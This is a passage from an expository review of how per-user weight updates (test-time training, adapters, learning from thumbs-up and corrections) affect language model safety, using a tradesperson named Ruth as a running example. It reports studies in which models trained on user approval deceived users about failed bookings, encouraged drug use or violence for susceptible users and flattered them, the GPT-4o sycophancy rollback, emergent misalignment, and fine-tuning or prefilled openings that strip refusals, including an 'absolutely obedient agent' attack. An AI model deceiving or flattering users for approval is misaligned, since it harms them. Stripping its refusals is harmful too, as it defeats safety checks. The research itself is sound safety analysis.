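The product in brackets is positive when the weight changes that make the question more likely also make the answer more likely. It was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches, each containing 50 questions with their reference answers. A batch with a non-negative product could still contain questions for which the update hurts. The argument also applies when y is an answer that the developer would not want the model to give.

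Hu and colleagues tested TLM on 5,000 questions from each of four fields, scoring answers by the words they share with a reference answer. In their main setting, the adapter trains on all 5,000 questions before the model answers any of them. They also tried an online setting, in which the adapter changes once every 100 questions. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Field | No updates | All questions first | Online |
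|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The online column is more relevant to an assistant in use, which cannot train on questions it has not yet received. The gains there are about 5 or 6% in medicine and finance, 14% in geography and 89% in agriculture, where the starting score was very low. The headline claim of at least 20% comes from the main setting, but even there Llama-2-13B gained only 16% in finance.

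Skipping easy text made little difference to the scores. In the main setting, it excluded fewer than 5% of the questions and raised the geography score from 0.319 to 0.321. It saved much more training in the online setting, where TLM trained on only 1,514 of the 5,000 questions because the rest had become predictable. One user's adapter under this rule would probably change a lot in the first weeks, then more slowly until the user took up a new subject.

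### When an update becomes personalization

Test-time training becomes personalization when the weight changes last beyond the request and the training data is the user's own words. Akyürek and colleagues discard their adapter after each puzzle. TLM keeps its adapter from one question to the next, but the questions come from pooled datasets, so the adapter fits a field such as medicine rather than a person.

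Researchers usually reset the weights after each answer because they treat test questions as unrelated. One person's messages are closely related, which is a reason to keep the updates. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotics experiment in which a controller that learned from its own video stream improved much more when its weights were never reset. Keeping the updates would also preserve any unhelpful ones.

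In the arrangement that Feng and colleagues call session-persistent test-time learning, a chat service keeps a separate adapter for each conversation. The adapter φ starts at zero. At turn t, the model answers the user's message q using the adapter left over from the previous turn, and the service then trains the adapter on that message:

φ(t) = U(φ(t−1), q(t))

The model's replies never become training data, and the service discards the adapter when the conversation ends. If Ruth sends six messages, updates on the first five help shape the answer to the sixth. Those five messages are also in the context window, so they influence the answer twice. Deleting one from the transcript would remove it from the context but not undo its update.

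The rule allows the service to keep the adapter. *WASP* (2026) describes an adapter that is updated over a user's whole history in time order. The history arrives in chunks of at most eight items or 4,096 tokens, and each chunk produces one update. The model then has to generate the items in the next chunk before training on them. As in Tandon and colleagues' design, the updating procedure is itself trained beforehand, here on other users, over runs of up to 16 chunks. This is closer to how a personal assistant would work than OPPU's one-off training.

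Two other recent methods build personal fast weights. *ProTTT* (2026) uses written profiles in its preparatory training so that later updates capture user information useful across several tasks. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the technique to reward models, which predict how well a person will receive an answer. It updates the weights using that person's approval and disapproval.

One-off updates can also be combined into a lasting adapter. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a hypernetwork produces an adapter for each query by mixing ready-made ones. Averaging the mixtures for half of a benchmark's queries gave a single fixed adapter that still helped with the other half. However, one person's requests may have much less in common than a benchmark's queries, which share a task.

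| Method | Text it trains on | When the change ends |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Examples supplied with a task | After the task |
| Tandon and colleagues | The document being read | After the document |
| TLM | Questions in one field, pooled | After the whole set of questions |
| Feng and colleagues | One user's messages | After the conversation |
| *WASP* | One user's history | No fixed end |

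### What training on a request does to refusals

All these methods mainly aim to improve predictions or answers. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, measured how test-time training affects refusals. In the one condition without adversarial data, each of seven open-weight models took a few gradient steps on only the plain wording of a request, answered the request and returned to its original weights.

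The team used 50 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and a separate check excluded gibberish. Without updates, the models gave at least one harmful answer to an average of 4% of the requests. With LoRA updates, the average was 17%. On a second set of 100 requests, the average rose from about 5% to 23%.

The 17% is an average of each model's worst result across four numbers of training steps. An operator would have to choose the number of steps in advance, and at any single setting the average was between about 6% and 13%. One harmful answer in ten tries is also a strict standard. When every answer is counted separately, the harmful share rose from about 1% to 8%, again taking each model's worst setting.

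Only some of the smaller models contributed to the rise. Of the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion weights, one never exceeded its starting rate of 2%, and the other rose from 4% to at most 8%, a difference of two requests. Such updates may affect larger models less, or the settings may have suited them less well, since the team reused settings from smaller models without retuning them. Plain updates through a commercial fine-tuning service had no effect on either of the two models tested, one of which had 120 billion weights.

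After training on harmless questions about sensitive topics, most of the models also refused fewer of those questions. Antonelli and colleagues conclude from all their tests that the updates make a model more compliant in general, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A few training steps on a short text can therefore weaken refusals in some models even when the text contains no harmful answer. But the text in these tests was itself a harmful request, and the model answered that same request immediately afterwards. Ruth's adapter would train on boiler quotes and complaints about late invoices. Antonelli and colleagues did not test whether a model first updated on ordinary messages like these becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

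They also reset the weights after every answer, so small changes could not build up. Feng and colleagues let updates accumulate and compared sessions with updates on and off, but a simulated hostile user wrote the messages.

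## Updating weights from one user's feedback

Test-time training on a user's messages teaches a model to predict her words, but it doesn't show whether she liked the answers. A system can learn that from her thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and from the plentiful feedback in what she types next. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages refined or corrected an earlier request, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of users' messages were refinements or corrections.

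### From a correction to a weight change

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can work with files on the user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the assistant's underlying model while people use the assistant. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behavior.

Suppose Ruth asks for a revised quote, and the assistant writes one without opening the file with her measurements. She replies, "You should have checked the file first." Another language model, acting as a judge, reads the answer and her reply.

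The judge votes +1 if the reply suggests that the answer worked, −1 if the user corrects it or asks for a change, and 0 if the reply is ambiguous. Here the vote r is −1. For each token in the answer, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the assistant wrote it. The loss from the vote is

L(vote) = max(−rρ, −r × clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28))

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With r = −1, the loss falls as ρ falls, until the token is 20% less likely than before. Every token in the quote gets the same push, even the customer's name, because a vote can't show which part was wrong or what should have come instead.

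Ruth's reply does say what should have come instead, so the judge also writes a hint, such as "Read the job file before writing the quote." The system adds the hint to her original request and runs the model over the answer it has already written. At each position, it compares the next-token probabilities with and without the hint. The model with the hint is the teacher and the model without it is the student. Suppose the probabilities for the first word are:

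| Next token | Without hint | With hint | Log gap | Gap × probability without hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | −0.42 |
| "First" | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | +0.18 |
| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The system caps each log gap at 1 in either direction. For each of the student's four likeliest tokens, it then puts the number in the last column into the same loss formula in place of r, and adds the results to get L(hint). The combined loss gives both signals equal weight by default:

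L = L(vote) + L(hint)

Both signals make "Here" less likely, but only the hint makes "First" more likely. After enough of these steps, the assistant may begin with "First, let me read the file" even without the hint. A context-level memory would instead have kept the hint as a note.

If Ruth had written "thanks, looks good", the judge would have voted +1 and written no hint, and L(hint) would have been zero. Hints are therefore rarer than votes but carry more information.

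Hints can also make training unstable when they lead the teacher to favor tokens that the student would almost never produce. To limit this, the judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. With a 32-billion-parameter model, choosing a hint at random instead raised the number of sessions needed to learn a preference from 12.5 to 16.1.

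### Three users training one model

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users played by a language model, whose tasks were based on grade-school math problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, with no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!" The users never mentioned these preferences in the opening message of a session. A method succeeded once the assistant's first answer satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

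The table gives the number of sessions needed, averaged over five runs with a four-billion-weight model. Mem0 and Cognee, which Wang and colleagues describe as memory and skill-evolution methods, leave the weights unchanged.

| Method | Three users together | Each user separately |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
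| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The headline figure of 10.3 sessions comes from all three users training one shared model. When each user trained a separate model, the system needed an average of 15.0 sessions, almost exactly as many as the memory methods. Weight updates took more sessions than Mem0 for the student (19.2 versus 13.4) but fewer for the teaching assistant (11.8 versus 16.0).

This experiment doesn't show that a model learns faster from private weight updates than from stored text. The updates still have the advantage of adding nothing to the prompt, but the training setup used eight graphics cards.

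Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training helped because the three users' goals were linked. The amount of data may also have mattered, because after ten sessions with each user, the shared model has trained on about thirty. The users also never wanted opposite answers to the same request. If Ruth wants blunt quotes and another user wants chatty ones, a shared model needs a way to tell the two users apart.

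Wang and colleagues did not report whether the model still refused harmful requests after training. They list malicious feedback and leaks of private information as open problems.

### Learning from logged conversations

Jin and colleagues also trained one shared model for many users, but on saved WildChat conversations instead of live ones. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has two versions. In the first, when a user corrected an answer, Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the answer to follow the correction, which gives a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the second, for requests with no correction, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst for that user.

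Both versions use a written summary p of the user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations. For a request x, training increases

log σ(β[log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy. The expression grows when the model being trained favors y⁺ over y⁻ more than the frozen copy does. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to each pair.

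OpenAI's o3 model compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original answer. Without the summary in the prompt, the rewriting version raised the win rate on personalization from 38.2% to 54.6%. With the summary, the rate rose from 39.8% to 62.5%. The summary added less than two points before training and about eight afterwards, so the summary and the trained weights worked better together.

This result depended on discarding much of the feedback. Jin and colleagues dropped low-quality prompts and rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer. Training raised the overall win rate by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 points without it. Users' corrections are sometimes harmful or inconsistent with their earlier requests, and a private adapter trained on every correction would learn those too.

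Data from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same amount from 10 users. But that test measured how well a shared model serves many people, so it doesn't mean that training a model on Ruth's own feedback would serve her badly.

### Saving the same correction as text

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that learns from similar corrections without changing any weights. It keeps a separate set of short notes for each user. If the notes don't settle a request, the assistant asks before acting. If the user objects afterwards, a language model decides whether the objection is worth saving and, if so, either rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

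In one example, a user called Kate has said that her favorite drink is Coke. When she is sleepy, the assistant brings her a Coke, and she explains that she prefers tea at those times. Asking in advance would not have caught this, because the assistant already had a note about drinks and saw no need to ask.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household robot tasks with 40 simulated users and shopping tasks with 20. Halfway through, they changed the users' preferences and gave the assistant a chance to adapt. The table gives success rates on new household tasks, which the assistant had to complete without further feedback:

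| Feedback used for learning | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

An assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. It recovered when it also received corrections. On the shopping tasks, the full system reached 70.3% after the change, compared with 27.0% for the assistant with no memory.

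A note can change as soon as Ruth objects, but OpenClaw-RL collects 16 training samples before each weight update. Liang and colleagues did not compare PAHF with weight training, so the closest comparison is still Wang and colleagues' test against Mem0 and Cognee.

### Approval is not the same as benefit

A user can be pleased with an answer that harms her. Suppose Ruth asks whether a cracked boiler flue can wait until spring. The assistant says no, and she tells it to try again. Under the instructions for OpenClaw-RL's judge, any request for a change counts as negative feedback, so the judge should vote −1, and training will make the safe answer less likely. If the assistant then agrees that the flue can wait and she thanks it, the judge should vote +1.

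Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, and let it talk to simulated users who rated its answers. They then trained it to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

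| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encouraged drug use, theft or violence |
| Travel and other bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claimed success, or talked the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience | Left out the drawbacks |
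| Political questions | Agreement | Agreed even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training, partly because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to reward them. The researchers also concede that the setup for risky actions is unrealistic. But the original model almost never gave such answers, except in some of the risky-action conversations. The harmful answers arose through random variation in the model's replies, and training reinforced them despite the model's earlier safety training. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights.

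In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety data had little effect in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better. In the booking setting, though, the model trained this way tried more subtly to put the user off the trip instead of lying that the booking had succeeded.

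### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

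OpenAI's tests before release did not measure sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive user data. It later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

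This failure was much milder than the ones Williams and colleagues produced, and feedback was only one of several causes. However, the feedback came from real people, and real test users preferred the worse model.

### What later research changed

Later experiments confirmed that people can approve of answers that harm them. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, summarize a study by Cheng and colleagues from the same year. Sycophantic answers made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, yet they rated the sycophantic models higher and trusted them more.

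Other research weakens the idea that human feedback favors flattery in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human choices between answers. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. They also calculated this gap for moral and interpersonal claims on which the user was wrong:

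| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had asked | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and it often appears where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. But of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is closest to the feedback an assistant gets from its own users, because its voters are the users themselves. They preferred agreement most clearly when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The datasets contain different conversations, so the difference may not come entirely from who was voting.

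Automated judges can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasize values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favor agreement. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the same model trained with judges told to play those values down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A system like OpenClaw-RL could therefore pick up a bias from its judge as well as from its user.

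### Whether other users' disagreement is a check

When a developer trains one model on everyone's feedback, other people's reactions can correct Ruth's. If she likes being told that cracked flues can wait, other users may object to the same advice. One way to see how much this helps is to write user u's rating of an answer as

rating = benefit + b + e(u)

where b is a bias that most people share and e(u) is whatever is particular to that user. Averaging over many users makes e(u) mostly cancel out, but leaves b untouched. The GPT-4o update is an example of b, since pooled feedback from a very large number of people still favored a more flattering model.

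The averaging also works only if the model has to treat all users alike. In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, 98% of users rewarded good advice, but this did not protect the other 2%, because the model could distinguish the two groups. A shared model with enough information about each user can learn a different e(u) for each one.

With private adapters, no user's feedback is averaged with anyone else's. Ruth's adapter doesn't need to distinguish her feedback from other users', because all of it comes from her. Williams and colleagues write in a footnote that they would expect user-specific adapters to worsen the effects they found. They did not test this, but it follows from how such adapters learn. Filtering out e(u) altogether would not solve the problem, because e(u) includes Ruth's taste for blunt answers as well as her mistakes about flues, and her approval looks the same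 in both cases.

Private adapters keep one person's bad feedback from affecting everyone else. If Ruth trains her assistant to excuse cracked flues, her neighbor's assistant will still warn him about them. But the fault in her assistant would probably be harder to notice than one in a shared model. GPT-4o changed for all its users at once, and OpenAI saw the problem within two days, whereas a million adapters could each go wrong in a different way.

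Besides fellow users, the people affected by a user's situation could provide some protection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a model list these people, such as the partner in a quarrel, and judge whether each would accept or veto a proposed answer. They then train the model to prefer answers that nobody vetoes. On average over four models, this cut endorsement of users' stated plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the trained models still sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%.

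Ruth's customers would be obvious candidates for a veto on advice about flues. But the vetoes come from the model's own guesses about what people would accept, so they can miss anything the model fails to consider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on shared models, without a stream of feedback from one user working against the vetoes.

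## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training

Few studies of personalized weights have checked whether the models refuse less after personalization. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where researchers train a safety-trained model further on everyday tasks and compare its refusals before and after.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat using three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with suitable answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images, for which the team added an image encoder to Llama. They trained each model for one pass through the data, then tested it on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the rates below count only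 answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rate rose in all five cases, although even the worst model gave fully harmful answers to fewer than a third of the requests. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But a provider can screen training data for harmful examples, and a dataset like Dolly would pass because it contains none.

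Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the officially recommended settings. A higher learning rate or smaller batches generally made the damage to safety training worse, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. A system that learns from one user may have to use small batches because that user's data arrives slowly. OpenClaw-RL, for example, updates after every 16 samples, whereas the recommended batch size for Llama was 128.

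Harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training much less in some models than in others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two models on three narrower tasks. Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on chat summaries, to 15.4% after database queries and to 3.3% after grade-school math. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% after training on the same data.

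### How much the measurements vary

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how far one such measurement can be trusted. They trained LoRA adapters for two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

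Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests answered in every combination. But after four passes through Dolly, Llama models that differed only in their random seed answered from 73% to 82% of the requests. Even a single model gave different results in repeated tests, because its output is partly random. A gap of a few points between two personalization methods, each trained once, would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. For the same reason, a safety test on a handful of users' adapters would give only a rough estimate of how the rest behave.

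Fraser and colleagues then had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and trained it on its own answers. This did much less damage, and one pass through the self-written Dolly answers even made the model safer. Training alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, and the data's unfamiliar content or format seems to matter more. An adapter trained on answers that the assistant wrote and Ruth approved might do less harm than one trained on quotes she wrote herself. The comparison is loose, though, because training only on the answers she liked would still shift the model away from its usual answers.

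Fraser and colleagues also cite He and colleagues, who found that the harmless examples that most weakened safety training tended to contain lists, bullet points or math. A boiler quote usually fits this pattern because it lists parts and prices.

Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download pages they cite are for the plain pretrained versions, which have little safety training to lose. If they used those versions, part of the rise may simply reflect the models learning to follow instructions.

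Refusal counts also don't measure how harmful the answers are. On requests for hate speech, fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more toxic on average. Llama's answers changed much less in tone, even though it complied more often.

### What a hundred examples can do

Dolly's 14,624 examples are far more than the average user's history in the OPPU tests, which had 960 items at most. But small datasets can also do serious damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on only 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, that took 25 update steps. They also tried 5,000 examples, and they repeated everything with rank-32 LoRA adapters. The table shows harmful-compliance rates, and its middle rows are for Llama models that Guo and colleagues had first given extra safety training.

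| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

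The full fine-tuning also reduced the models' general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An operator who ran any general test would probably reject such a model. The LoRA versions kept most of their ability, scoring 68.2% and 65.3%, so a user could keep using one without noticing a problem.

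The LoRA results are also the closest to a per-user adapter. After training on 100 examples, the two standard models complied with harmful requests slightly less often than before. After 5,000, Llama answered almost half of them. At ten exchanges a day, Ruth would reach 5,000 in about 16 months.

A small adapter is not always safe even at 100 examples. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two smaller models and had another model score their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The average scores with LoRA were:

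| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 grade-school math problems | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 1.10 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's adapters for math and summaries left it unchanged. Of the harmless data, math weakened Qwen's safety training the most, but it weakened Llama-2's the least of the three tasks that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested. The subject of the data alone is evidently a poor guide to how much fine-tuning weakens safety training.

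### Harmful data and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on narrow but harmful data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. A model that has only lost some refusals is dangerous mainly when someone asks it for something harmful, but this one gave harmful answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming.

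Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and excluded test questions on the training data's subject. The control models showed almost no increase in bad behavior, so in these tests emergent misalignment came from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

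Other results blur the boundary a little. Domingues and colleagues list studies in which innocuous-looking data, such as statements of aesthetic preference, produced emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers people had posted on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect may be entangled with forgetting, with the model reverting toward patterns from before its safety training.

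Reported rates of emergent misalignment warrant some caution. According to Domingues and colleagues, most studies test models on only a few questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and the measured rate depends on the choice of judge and scoring threshold. A model can also look misaligned because fine-tuning has made it less capable.

Ruth's boiler quotes are harmless data. But if the system trained on answers because she had thanked the assistant for them, and those answers said that cracked flues can wait, the data would be closer to the bad medical and risky financial advice that researchers use to cause emergent misalignment. In Springer and colleagues' tests, a LoRA adapter trained on 100 examples of risky financial advice raised Llama's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 4.71. An update system driven by approval could therefore start with harmless data and gradually come to train on harmful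 data.

### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also tested the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Starting each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its harmful-compliance rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned from ordinary writing that people who apologize for being unable to help rarely go on to help.

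Conversely, when the researchers started the safety-trained model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, the model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%.

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful opening) × p(harmful continuation, given that opening)

The chance of a harmful response is the chance of a harmful opening multiplied by the chance that the model continues harmfully after it. Safety training can make this product small by lowering only the first factor. If the chance of a harmful opening is 1% and the chance of a harmful continuation is 80%, the product is 0.8%, and the model looks safe. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 30% and leaves the second unchanged, the product rises to 24%.

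To find out where safety training had made a difference, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions along the text of harmful answers. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability in the safety-trained model and q is its probability in the pretrained model. D is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

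How developers collect safety data helps explain this. A person writing an example refusal puts the refusal at the start and is unlikely to write half a set of bomb instructions first. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores answers the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, its answers almost never include a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

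Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly undoes the model's learned tendency to open with a refusal. The safe model gives the first tokens of harmful answers a very low probability, so those tokens produce the largest gradients. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The argument is less direct for harmless data. Models don't refuse requests for boiler quotes, so training on these quotes doesn't directly overwrite refusals. But it teaches the model to start with the substance of an answer, and the same weights affect how it starts its response to a harmful request. The best evidence is an experiment in which Qi, Panda and colleagues kept the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning. Training on chat summaries then raised Llama's rate of harmful answers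 to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the constraint, and the model learned the task almost as well.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmless examples they had written, in which the model called itself an absolutely obedient agent and began tasks with a fixed phrase of agreement. After ten passes over these examples, its harmfulness rate had risen from 0% to 87.3%. This was a designed attack, and the test requests addressed the model by its obedient name, so ordinary personal data should have a much milder effect. But a preference about how answers begin, such as Ruth's dislike of pleasantries, affects the same few tokens that most refusals depend on. An adapter that trains the model to skip "I'm afraid" would therefore deserve a safety test, even if the user's request was innocent.

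*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow in this sense. It cites Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose measurements covered Llama-2 and Gemma models with about seven billion weights.

### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues ask why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training at all. Earlier research found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behavior, while removing a random 3% has a negligible effect. If safety depends on so few of the possible changes to a model, unrelated training should barely affect it. On average, a random change to n weights has only d/n of its squared length in any d chosen directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that is one part in eight million.

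Their answer is that training may well miss the sensitive directions at first and then curve into them. A toy model with two weights shows how. Let a be a weight that helps with Ruth's quotes and has no effect on refusals, and let b be a weight that refusals depend on. Both start at zero, and the training loss on her quotes is

loss = −a − kab

At the start, changing b makes no difference to the loss, so training moves only a. Once a is above zero, though, raising b lowers the loss as well. The larger a gets, the harder training pushes on b. After a short training time t,

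a ≈ t and b ≈ kt²/2

If the model was safest when b was zero, the damage for small b grows with its square:

damage = ½λb² ≈ λk²t⁴/8

Here λ measures how sharply safety falls as b changes, and k measures how strongly the two weights interact. Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Springer and colleagues derive a version of this law for a full-sized model under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must depend on a small number of sensitive directions, training must begin almost entirely outside those directions, and the curvature of the training loss (k in the toy model) must then accelerate the weights into them. They measure damage as the fall in the average log-probability of safe answers, and conclude that this damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

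Doubling the number of training steps therefore multiplies the damage by 2⁴, or 16. The table compares the fourth-power law with growth proportional to t², given damage of 0.0001 after ten steps.

| Steps | Damage at t⁴ | Typical probability of a safe answer at t⁴, compared with the start | Damage at t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |
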